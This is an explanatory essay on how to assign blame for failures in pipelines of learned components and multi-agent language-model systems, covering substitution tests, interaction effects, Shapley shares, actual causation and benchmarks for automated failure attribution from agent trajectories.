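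Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show association, not responsibility, and that the recorded runs capture "observed rather than true causal dependencies". They also recognize that a small error in one component can pass its own checks and cause a visible failure in the next. They introduced the counts partly to address this, but if the detector always passes its checks, its count stays at zero no matter how many runs are recorded.

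The detector can also miss objects without breaking its relations. If it misses a speed sign in fog, its relations still hold because it has added no objects and none of the remaining boxes have moved. SETA's algorithm adds a deviation to any component that runs on only one of the two images, if something else in the run has broken a relation. It can therefore attribute the detector's miss to the speed-sign classifier, which never received the sign from the foggy image.

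Splitting the counts gives a better indication. In the speed-sign example, the classifier changes its label in 80% of the images where the box moved and in 1.4% of the others, which suggests that the detector is responsible. But fog thick enough to move the box may also hide the digits. An engineer could check this with a simple substitution test, by cropping the foggy image using the original box and giving that crop to the classifier.

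## What if the parts fail only in combination?

Cropping a foggy image with the box from the clear one is an example of a substitution test. The investigator replaces one component's output with a correct output, runs the rest of the pipeline, and checks whether the final output improves. This works well when a single part is at fault. When two faults combine, either replacement alone may seem to solve the whole problem, or neither may change anything.

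### Correcting an image captioner by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi and colleagues ran substitution tests on a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three learned stages:

1. A detector lists words for what the image seems to contain, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model, which doesn't see the image, writes 500 likely captions from those words.
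3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best match.

No perfect version of any stage existed, so crowdworkers corrected the stages' outputs for 1,000 images. They added missing words to the detector's list and deleted wrong ones, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. Workers also rated the final captions. The full set of corrections cost $1,850.

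| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped about half as much again.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. Combinations may still matter even though these averages are close, because images where two corrections help only together can offset images where either one would have been enough.

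One obstacle to assigning blame is entanglement, where the components depend on each other so closely that their errors can't be separated. For example, the system captioned a photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender, but with a low score of 0.57. The language model then put the blender into an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

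The other obstacle is non-monotonic error, where correcting a component can make the final output worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption placed the bear on top of one. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, apparently because the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses.

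The same effect may also appear in the averages. Correcting only the objects on the detector's list gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, and correcting the activities as well gave 68.0%. The difference is only 11 images, so it could be due to chance.

Even with all three stages corrected, 13.1% of the captions were unsatisfactory. Some of the remaining problems were in the design. For example, "guitar" was not in the vocabulary, so no correction could add the word to a caption.

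### What counts as a correct output?

The workers who did the reranker's job could see the image, so they could avoid captions that repeated the detector's mistakes. Part of the reranker's gain therefore came from making up for faults in earlier stages.

In a car, replacing the brake command with the correct one prevents every crash that braking could have prevented, whichever part was faulty, so it doesn't identify the faulty part. To find the fault, an investigator should replace a component's output with what it should have produced from the input it received. An engineer who only wants to know where an improvement would help most can use the output that is correct for the actual situation.

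This affects how to interpret the high repair rates in recent work. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a tool that finds dangerous scenarios for a simulated driving system and identifies the module responsible. To check these results, the researchers reran each scenario with perfect outputs from the identified module. This prevented 89.2% of the violations attributed to perception, 89.3% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that navigate by following instructions in ordinary language. Repair rates ranged from 81.30% to 96.69%, and were lower for perception, memory and planning than for the final decision.

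*Where Did It Go Wrong?* attributes the lower rates to errors that spread from early stages to later ones. Another reason is that a correction near the end of a pipeline passes through fewer parts that could spoil it. In the driving test, the substitute planner and controller always made the safest possible decision, which would probably have prevented most crashes whatever had caused them. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence that a component was at fault if the component comes late in the pipeline.

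### When a replacement changes nothing

A component may still be faulty even if repairing it doesn't fix the failure. If radar and lidar both miss a van, for example, the fusion code will drop the van even when the camera detector lists it correctly. Replacing a faulty camera detector's output with a perfect list therefore changes nothing.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports this kind of masking in an agent that invests in a simulated market. The market is always in one of three hidden states: rising, stagnant or in crisis. A detector estimates the state, a generator uses the estimate to produce possible future returns, and an optimizer chooses the investments. The agent's score is its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

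The detector was poor, but giving the generator the true state raised the ratio by only 0.041 (margin of error 0.153). The generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between a rising market and a crisis, so better information about the state hardly reached the optimizer. Bypassing the generator raised the ratio from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani therefore calls the detector's part in the losses "unresolved".

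The value of a correction also depends on what the system can do with it. For an ideal investor who could only switch between two fixed portfolios, perfect knowledge of the state added about 0.07 to the ratio, which was within the margin of error. The same knowledge added 0.28 when the investor had a separate portfolio for each state.

### Better parts and a worse system

Substitution tests usually try a perfect component, but engineers can usually build only a slightly better one, and the two can have opposite effects. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a system in which a model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to a car detector and a pedestrian detector. They improved the distance model, reducing its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained both detectors on its output. With one of the two detector designs they tried, the average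 precision, here out of 100, was as follows:

| Distances from | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| Improved model | 38.8 | 27.6 |
| Perfect measurements | 68.1 | 55.2 |

A substitution test would have correctly shown that the distance model was well worth improving, but the new model made both detectors worse. It was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

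The pedestrian detector should have benefited, because it was tested only on people within 20 metres. But its training set also included distant pedestrians, who now looked noisier, and this probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

Two models can make errors that cancel out. If a later component relies on the cancellation, correcting one of the models removes information that component needs. The system then fails, even though the corrected model isn't faulty in any ordinary sense.

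### Measuring an interaction

Engineers can measure how strongly two faults interact by testing every combination. Suppose a manufacturer updates the detector in cars whose lenses have begun to blur, and the share of vans missed is as follows:

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2% | 4% |
| Blurred images | 5% | 40% |

On its own, blur adds 3 points to the miss rate and the new detector adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the new detector would miss 7% of the vans in blurred images. It misses 40%, and the interaction is the difference:

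40 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 33 points

Engineers need all four rates. Cars on the road may provide only the 40% rate, so engineers have to measure the other three themselves, for example by running both detectors on sharp recordings and on artificially blurred copies. They can use the same design to compare pairings of language models and harnesses.

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured as ratios or differences. Blur raises the old detector's miss rate from 2% to 5%, and the update raises the miss rate on clean images from 2% to 4%. If these effects multiplied, the combined rate would be 10%, which shows no interaction on the ratio scale. Adding them gives 7%, so the same 10% shows an interaction of 3 points on the difference scale. A combined rate of 40% would show an interaction on both scales.

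Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects because the errors in all four rates add up. With 100 images in each group, the standard error of the interaction is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 33 points but not one of 3. Each additional component that may be faulty doubles the number of combinations, so ten components have 1,024.

Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of three repairs to what the optimizer receives from the generator. Correcting the average returns alone raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.020, correcting the scenarios alone raised it by 0.079, and correcting both raised it by 0.221. The two repairs together seem to help more than the sum of their separate gains, but with only six simulated markets, the margin of error for this extra gain included zero.

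### Dividing the rise between two causes

The miss rate rose by 38 points, from 2% to 40%. Engineers can divide this rise among the parts using the Shapley value, which here is each part's average contribution over the two possible orders.

| Order | Added by blur | Added by new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Blur first | 3 | 35 |
| New detector first | 36 | 2 |
| Average | 19.5 | 18.5 |

Each cause gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, so the blur gets 3 + 16.5 and the detector gets 2 + 16.5.

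*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the same method to forecasts of loan losses, which combine models of how many borrowers default, how much the lender then loses, and how many borrowers repay early. The calculation starts from the actual values and swaps in the models' estimates one at a time, in every possible order.

Shapley shares have some attractive properties: they add up to the total, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and two components that always have the same effect get equal shares. But these are rules for dividing the total fairly, and different systems can produce the same shares. Suppose the miss rates had been 2% with neither change, 21.5% with only the blur, 20.5% with only the new detector, and 40% with both. The two changes would not interact, yet their Shapley shares would still be 19.5 and 18.5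 percentage points.

The two systems need different repairs. With the original rates, cleaning the lens reduces the new detector's misses from 40% to 4%, so one repair is nearly enough. With the alternative rates, it reduces them only to 20.5%. An engineer can't tell the two systems apart from the Shapley shares alone, and should ask for all four rates. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of losses by financial AI agents, uses the Shapley value only to divide the total effect of infrastructure faults among individual messages, after measuring that total in another way.

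### Two necessary faults, or two sufficient ones

When a failure needs both faults, repairing either one prevents it, so measuring each repair separately counts the same failure twice. Removing the blur lowers the miss rate by 36 percentage points, and restoring the old detector lowers it by 35. These add up to 71 points, although the two faults together raised the miss rate by only 38.

Tests that repair one part at a time underestimate each part's role when either fault alone is enough to cause the failure. Suppose thick mud covers a car's camera lens, and the detector has never learned to recognize vans. A mechanic cleans the lens, and the car still misses a van. An engineer then puts the mud back to test a better detector on its own, and the car misses the van again. Judging by these tests, neither part is at fault.

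| | Both faults necessary | Either fault sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lens repaired | Van found | Van missed |
| Only the detector repaired | Van found | Van missed |
| Both repaired | Van found | Van found |
| Credit from single repairs | 100% each | 0% each |
| Shapley shares | 50% each | 50% each |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The same formula as before gives the interaction, with a missed van scored as 1 and a found van as 0. The sign of the interaction differs between the two cases, but the Shapley shares are identical. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same double counting and misses when investigators resample the steps of an AI agent. When no single repair works, an investigator should try repairing parts in pairs before ruling any out.

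### Actual causes

Courts often use the "but-for" test, which treats something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If mud on the lens and a fault in the detector were each enough to make the system miss the van, neither would pass this test, because the other would still have led to the crash. Under the test, the crash would then have no cause.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define an "actual cause" of a single event in a way that avoids this. They describe the situation with equations that give the value of each variable from the others. Let L be 1 if the lens is dirty, D be 1 if the detector is faulty, and M be 1 if the car misses the van. Then

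M = min(L, D) if both faults are necessary

M = max(L, D) if either is sufficient

A candidate is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the failure both happened.
2. In some variation of the situation, undoing the candidate would have prevented the failure. The variation must not prevent the failure by itself or interfere with the way it really came about.
3. The candidate contains nothing unnecessary.

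When either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, the investigator can test whether the mud is a cause by imagining a working detector. The van is still missed because of the mud, and cleaning the lens would now prevent the failure, so the mud is a cause. Imagining a clean lens shows in the same way that the detector is a cause too. Halpern and Pearl use the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. Both are causes of the fire, whether it needed two matches or one.

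Halpern (2015) later allowed fewer variations in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An investigator may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. If either fault is sufficient for the failure, the cause is then the pair of faults and each is only part of it, but if both are necessary, each is a cause by itself. The original definition gives the same answer in both cases.

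Under either version, an investigator can also recognize a fault that never had the chance to act. Suppose mud hides the van from a good detector, and the fusion code has a bug that would have dropped the van from its list. Cleaning the lens alone would not have made the car brake, because the bug would then have dropped the van. But in the actual run the fusion code dropped nothing, since the van was never on its list. If the investigator imagines a clean lens while holding fixed that the code dropped nothing, the car brakes, so the mud is a cause. Fixing the bug would have changed nothing in that run, whatever the investigator holds fixed, so the bug is not a cause. It still needs fixing, because it will make the car miss the next van even when the lens is clean.

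This reasoning needs a record of whether the fusion code dropped the van. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) makes the general point with two people who shoot at the same victim. To show whose bullet killed the victim, a lawyer needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the side on which the bullet entered. A log of only the image and the brake command lacks this kind of evidence.

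Researchers still disagree about how to define actual causation. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by how well they handle examples. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses one example where he agrees that his modified definition gives the wrong answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on that definition.

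### Degrees of responsibility

A part either is or is not an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote mattered, and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

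In the van example, the mud and the faulty detector each have a degree of 1 when both are necessary and 1/2 when either is sufficient. The scale therefore distinguishes the two cases, which have the same Shapley shares. However, the degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, rather than 1, so a court could not use them as shares to divide damages.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose a car brakes when any one of three sensors detects the van. If all three detect it, each has a degree of 1/3 for the braking, and the car could lose any two and still brake. A part with a degree of 1 would have no backup.

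Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible beforehand, weighted by probability. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A lawyer could instead argue about what someone should have known, for instance that a supplier should have tested the detector on blurred images. The definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment.

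### A specification problem?

Software engineers have dealt with interaction faults, which they call feature interactions, for decades. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Each plugin does what its author intended, and the fault is that nobody specified what should happen when a blog has both. Kästner and colleagues argue that failures between learned components are largely the same problem and that the same remedies should help. Engineers can test the whole system, inspect pairs of components for conflicts, keep components apart, or decide in advance how to settle disagreements, for example by having a car always obey the lowest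 speed that any of its components suggests.

A specification also makes faults easier to locate. In a tax program, each part's output is either right or wrong for its input, so the fault is in the first part whose output is wrong. Fixing that part never makes the program less correct, though it can expose another bug that the first had hidden.

The main objection, which Kästner and colleagues accept, is that learned components have no such specification to compare with their outputs. Worse, a learned component may have adapted to the mistakes of the one before it. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioner's reranker could learn to rank sentences about people lower because the earlier stages often get those wrong. No document would record this, and an engineer who corrected the earlier stages would have no warning that the reranker relied on their errors.

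Partial specifications can help. The manufacturer could require that a new detector miss no more than 5% of vans at a stated level of blur. The new detector in the example would fail this requirement, so it would clearly be to blame for the rise. But the requirement covers only the conditions someone thought to list, and a limit on the miss rate can't establish whether any single miss was a breach. The software view therefore helps more with preventing interaction faults than with assigning blame for a single failure.

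### Choosing the baseline

All these methods compare what happened with an alternative, and the choice of alternative affects who gets the blame. The supplier of the new detector can say that it misses only 4% of vans in clean images and blame the blur for the other 36 points. The owner of the cars can reply that the lenses were already blurred before the update, when the miss rate was 5%, and blame the update for the other 35 points. Both calculations are correct, and the Shapley value doesn't settle the dispute because it also needs a starting point, in this case clean images and the old detector.

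Halpern explains such disagreements by what people consider normal. People tend to blame whatever was unusual and treat the rest as background. Laws, contracts and common practice can all define what is normal. If a seat belt that did not meet the legal standard for strength breaks in a fatal crash, a court may consider it a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash. Similarly, blur within the car's operational design domain is normal, so the detector is at fault. But if a contract requires the owner to replace such lenses, the neglected lens is to blame.

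Halpern acknowledges that this gives whoever builds the model a lot of freedom, because they can rule out almost any suspected component as a cause by calling its behaviour normal. That is another reason to prefer a standard that was set before the failure.

The result of a substitution test also depends on the replacement, which serves as the baseline. Putting back the old detector reduces the misses in blurred images from 40% to 5%, so the new detector accounts for 35 percentage points. A perfect detector would reduce the misses to zero, so the new one would account for all 40 points, including the 5 that the old detector would also have missed.

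## Can the step where an AI agent went wrong be read off its record?

The tests in the previous section need a system that engineers can change and rerun. After an AI agent fails, its developer may have only the trajectory, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. A trajectory can be hundreds of steps long and involve several agents, each a language model with its own role and instructions. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether another language model can do this by reading the trajectory.

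### Which step is the responsible one?

Suppose a team of agents has to find the year a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1936.

1. A manager agent asks a search agent for the opening year.
2. The search agent reads a page that gives two dates and reports 1932, the year construction began.
3. A writing agent drafts an answer with 1932 in it.
4. A checking agent, whose job is to compare drafts with their sources, approves the draft.
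5. The manager submits 1932.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for this task called Who&When. They define the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would reverse the failure:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the trajectory, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same trajectory with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have produced a correct answer. Step 2 comes first, so the search agent is responsible.

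Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which every continuation fails:

t* = min { t : Ω(first t steps, then c) = 0 for every possible continuation c }

Ω is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After step 2 the team could still have recovered, because the checking agent was there to catch such mistakes. Chen and colleagues assign this kind of failure to the step where the checking agent misses the error, here step 4.

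The two definitions lead to different repairs. One repair would change how the search agent reads pages, and the other would change how the checking agent compares drafts with those pages. Either repair would have been enough in this run.

Neither formula quite matches how people use it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that when a step is corrected, the actions after it become correct too. Read literally, this would make a harmless misspelling in step 1 a decisive error, since correcting it and everything after it produces the right answer. Their annotators looked for severe mistakes instead. The second formula can place the blame too late. The manager could have opened the page itself before submitting, so failure was not strictly inevitable until step 5. Only the added rule about the checker's role moves the blame back to step 4.

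A run with two independent mistakes may have no responsible step under the first definition, because correcting either one alone still leaves a wrong answer. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This requires a measure of partial success, because if an answer can only be right or wrong, neither correction alone reduces the failure and the two steps tie.

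The error can also originate in the instruction an agent was given. If the manager had asked for the year construction began, the search agent would have been right to report 1932. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the instruction as the responsible step when it already contains the error and the agent follows it faithfully.

Researchers sometimes mix the definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as finding where a failure becomes unrecoverable, but part of its test data comes from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose labels mark the earliest decisive error.

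### From 14% to about half

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs are short, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 are long, averaging 51.6. The short runs come from teams that a program assembled for each question, and the long ones from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

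Three experts divided up the runs. For each run, they named one agent and one step, explained the mistake, and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed these until all three agreed. Finally, each expert checked some of another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts based their labels on reading the logs and did not rerun the systems with the chosen step corrected.

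Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled step. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. It found the most steps when it read one at a time, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. It was best at naming the agent that made the mistake when it read the whole log, with 53.5% accuracy. On logs of 93 steps or more, it found almost none of the right steps with any of the three methods.

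Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results in October 2026:

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
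| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The test sets were small, apparently 28 long runs and 63 short ones. Every published percentage for the long runs is a multiple of 1/28 (39.29%, for example, is 11/28), and every percentage for the short runs is a multiple of 1/63. That is about half of the benchmark's 58 long runs and exactly half of its 126 short ones. The other half presumably went into training the probes described below.

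Opus 4.8 got 11 of the 28 long runs right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 58%. It beat Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra by only one run, so the order of the models on long runs means little. GPT-5.6 Terra got 33 of the 63 short runs right, which gives an interval of 40% to 64%. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because GPT-4o's best result on the long runs was about 12%, achieved by combining two of the methods.

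Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs and the right step in 10. In the other 13 of those 23 runs, it blamed the right agent for the wrong action, which is easy to do when the same few agents act many times. Agent accuracy can also overstate a method's skill, because some agents cause far more failures than others. In LongRCA Bench, which draws its runs from five sources, always blaming the agent role most often at fault in each source would be right 40.3% of the time. The best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested on the full benchmark named the right agent 51.1% of the time.

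Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined over many runs. Across the long Who&When runs, all three GPT-4o methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, which may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

### Looking inside the model

A model that gives the wrong answer may still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information in seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, each of its layers produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step and trained a probe to give the labelled failing step a high score:

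s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ denotes the rescaled activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score. The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models.

| | Best of three prompts | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Long runs | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

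The probe results don't fully justify that name. Each probe learned from labelled failures, while the prompted models saw no labels. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranking program on the words and letter sequences in each step, without any language model. The program found the right step in 37.5% of Who&When's short runs, about as often as the weakest probes. Some of the probes' advantage therefore probably comes from learning what a labelled step tends to look like, which is little evidence of what information the model contains.

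The best probe, at 48%, did better than the word-based program. But the researchers trained two probes for every layer, or 56 for a model with 28 layers, and they describe no separate set of runs for choosing among them. If the published figures are for whichever probe did best on the test runs, they are partly luck. A word-based classifier trained and tested on the same runs as the probes would give a better idea of how much the activations add.

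Grafting provides somewhat stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues identified two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. The first group most often focuses on the failing step, and the second most influences the model's answer. When the model reads a new log, the method uses the first group to select a step, then adjusts the second to make the model more likely to name it. Grafting also beat each model's best prompt on both sets, so the models' attention carries usable information about the failing step. But the researchers needed the labels to choose the heads, so the result doesn't show that a model had identified the step and failed to report it.

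All seven models are small, and larger ones may not have the same gap. On the long runs, the best probe found 8 of the 28 steps, fewer than Opus 4.8 found just by answering the question.

### What the log leaves out

Sometimes the log doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose the log of the bridge search shows that the search agent reported 1932 but doesn't show the text it received. The agent may have correctly read a page that gave only that date, or one that the harness had cut off before the line with the opening year.

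Who&When records what each agent produced but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judge that for at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from those logs. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three agent systems. A program between the agents and the language model saved every request and response.

They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part mattered. GPT-4o made the diagnosis, working as an agent that could look up individual steps.

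| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Seeing the inputs helps more with finding the step that went wrong than with finding the agent responsible, probably because an agent's role is often clear from its outputs. A newer model would score higher throughout, but it still couldn't recover text missing from the record.

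Knowing the correct answer to the task also helped. Without it, step accuracy on the complete record fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. GPT-4o found the faulty step in 52% of the failures that began late in a run but in only 8% of those that began early. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later, and by then the log contains many other things that look wrong.

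### Results on long trajectories

LongRCA Bench was designed for this problem. It has 1,140 failed runs from programming, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, with a median length of 145 steps. Half of the runs continue for 48 steps or more after the step responsible for the failure.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7.6% of the responsible steps when it read each log in one go. Zhang, Feng and colleagues raised this to 24.1% with a method that summarizes the log in segments and picks out suspicious steps. The method then retrieves the original text of those steps and any recorded instructions that led to them, and checks whether the error was already in the instructions. On a sample of 200 runs, the method found 30.0% of the responsible steps with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

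Luo and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that works backward from the final result. It links steps through handoffs between agents and through distinctive names, numbers and phrases that reappear. A model then reads the linked steps in detail and sees only an outline of the rest. With two inexpensive models, the method found 21.8% and 23.6% of the responsible steps in LongRCA Bench, using less than half as much text as reading the whole log. Luo and colleagues did not compare it with the August method, so it is not known which is more accurate with the same model.

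They also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 58 long runs in Who&When, giving it the correct answers to the tasks. The best of six methods found the step where the agent went wrong in 21 runs (36.2%), and their own method found it in 19 (32.8%).

Most of the wrong answers are far from the labelled step. In the better of Luo and colleagues' two results on LongRCA Bench, only 36% of the answers were within five steps of it, and the average distance was 35 steps. A developer who starts reading at the suggested step will often be in the wrong part of the log.

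The length of a run is only part of the difficulty. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues grouped the runs by length, every method did best on the shortest group. But their own method did better on the longest group (23.6%) than on the second longest (18.6%). The groups also contain different kinds of task.

### How often do people agree?

A model's accuracy depends on human labels, and annotators often disagree. Two or more annotators independently labelled 294 of the runs in LongRCA Bench. Pairs of annotators chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart.

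The 40.3% agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how well a person would do on the same test. If two annotators are equally accurate and work independently, each can match the final label at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. The best method's 24% on the full benchmark is well short of 63%, but 100% is not a realistic target.

Annotators agreed more often in TraceElephant, where they had the complete inputs. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. The runs were also much shorter, so the complete inputs may not explain the higher agreement.

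*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is not just noise. Three experts read each of 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In the paper's example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts writing code first. The two blame different steps because they disagree about what a good run would have looked like.

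These percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement about the main mistake. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have agreed on the worst mistake and differed only on minor slips, which some marked and others noticed but left out.

Another conclusion from In and colleagues is that language models are better at this task than earlier benchmarks suggested. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. But this scale gives partial credit, so a model that ranks a minor slip first and the main mistake second gets a reasonable score here and zero on Who&When. The higher scores therefore don't show that the earlier benchmarks underestimated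 the models.

### Does one true step exist?

Each run in Who&When Pro contains a deliberately inserted error, so the responsible step is known. Duan and colleagues' word-based program found the right step in 90.9% of these runs, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. This might suggest that a single responsible step is easy to find when there is one, and that many natural failures have none.

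The program probably scored high on inserted errors because it had learned to recognize how they are written. It still found 86.8% of them when the researchers hid the words that carried the content. On agent systems absent from its training data, it was right 49.0% of the time, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%). Its high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence about whether natural failures have a single responsible step.

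LongRCA Bench suggests that people can usually agree on the step where an agent went wrong. Two experts reviewed the disagreements using written rules, and the final check removed only 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. But this agreement partly reflects the rules, and experts using TraceElephant's rules might have agreed just as firmly on different steps.

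In the bridge example, people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether to name step 2 or step 4. Whether the team would have answered correctly if the search agent had reported 1936 is a factual question, though the answer may be a probability because language models vary from run to run. If correcting any one of several steps would have fixed the answer, which of them to call responsible is a matter of definition. When a run contains only one serious mistake, and no later agent had the job of catching it, the two definitions will normally pick out the same step. Otherwise there is more than one reasonable answer, and a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the others wrong.

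A short list of suspect steps, with a reason and a proposed correction for each, may help developers more than a single answer. Duan and colleagues' program put the labelled step first in 37.5% of Who&When's short runs and among its top three in 77.8%. Because these runs are short, three random choices would include the labelled step 34.6% of the time. In the bridge example, a list containing steps 2 and 4 would let the developer repair both the search agent and the checker.

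Disagreement about what the agents should have done is harder to resolve, because it concerns a run that never happened. An analyst who blames the decision to write code first is predicting that a web search would have worked. Rereading the log cannot test that prediction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether correcting the steps their method flags makes the task succeed.

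## Does rerunning an agent from a changed step settle the cause?

Replay tests whether a different action at one step would have prevented a run from failing. An engineer restores the agent's state just before the suspect step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, the engineer repeats this many times and compares the failure rates with and without the change.

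Restarting the whole task is a poor substitute for rerunning from a changed step because it changes every step at once. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 536 failures of three agent systems on web tasks. Up to three unguided restarts produced an accepted answer in only 6.90% of cases. Of 162 reruns of successful runs, 85 failed. A different result after a restart is therefore weak evidence about any particular step.

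### What an engineer can change

*Causal Agent Replay* describes five changes that an engineer can make at a chosen step:

- let the same model choose its action again
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the model sees
- switch to another model from that step on

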